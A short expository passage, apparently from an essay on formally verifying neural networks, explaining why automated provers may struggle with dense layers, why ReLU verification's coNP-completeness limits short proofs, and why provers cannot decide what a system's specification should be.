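It is less clear how much automated provers will help with dense networks. A prover has to search among possible proofs, and their number grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that a prover can save an enormous amount of work by dividing the problem. A proof with 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices, there are only about two million. Programs written by people often divide this way because they consist of separate functions, but a dense layer has no obvious place to split the proof.

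Some proofs may also be long however clever the prover is. Verifying a ReLU network is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the same would hold for every problem in coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The networks people train may be easier than the worst case, and a prover might find structure in them that researchers have missed. But if small errors cancel only by chance, there may be no structure to find, and the proof would then have to include the long calculation.

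A prover also cannot determine what a system should do. An AI can suggest specifications or point out conflicts between them, but someone has to judge which one matches what users want. Where Intel's specifications for the Core i7 were wrong, a faster prover would still have checked the design against those wrong specifications.
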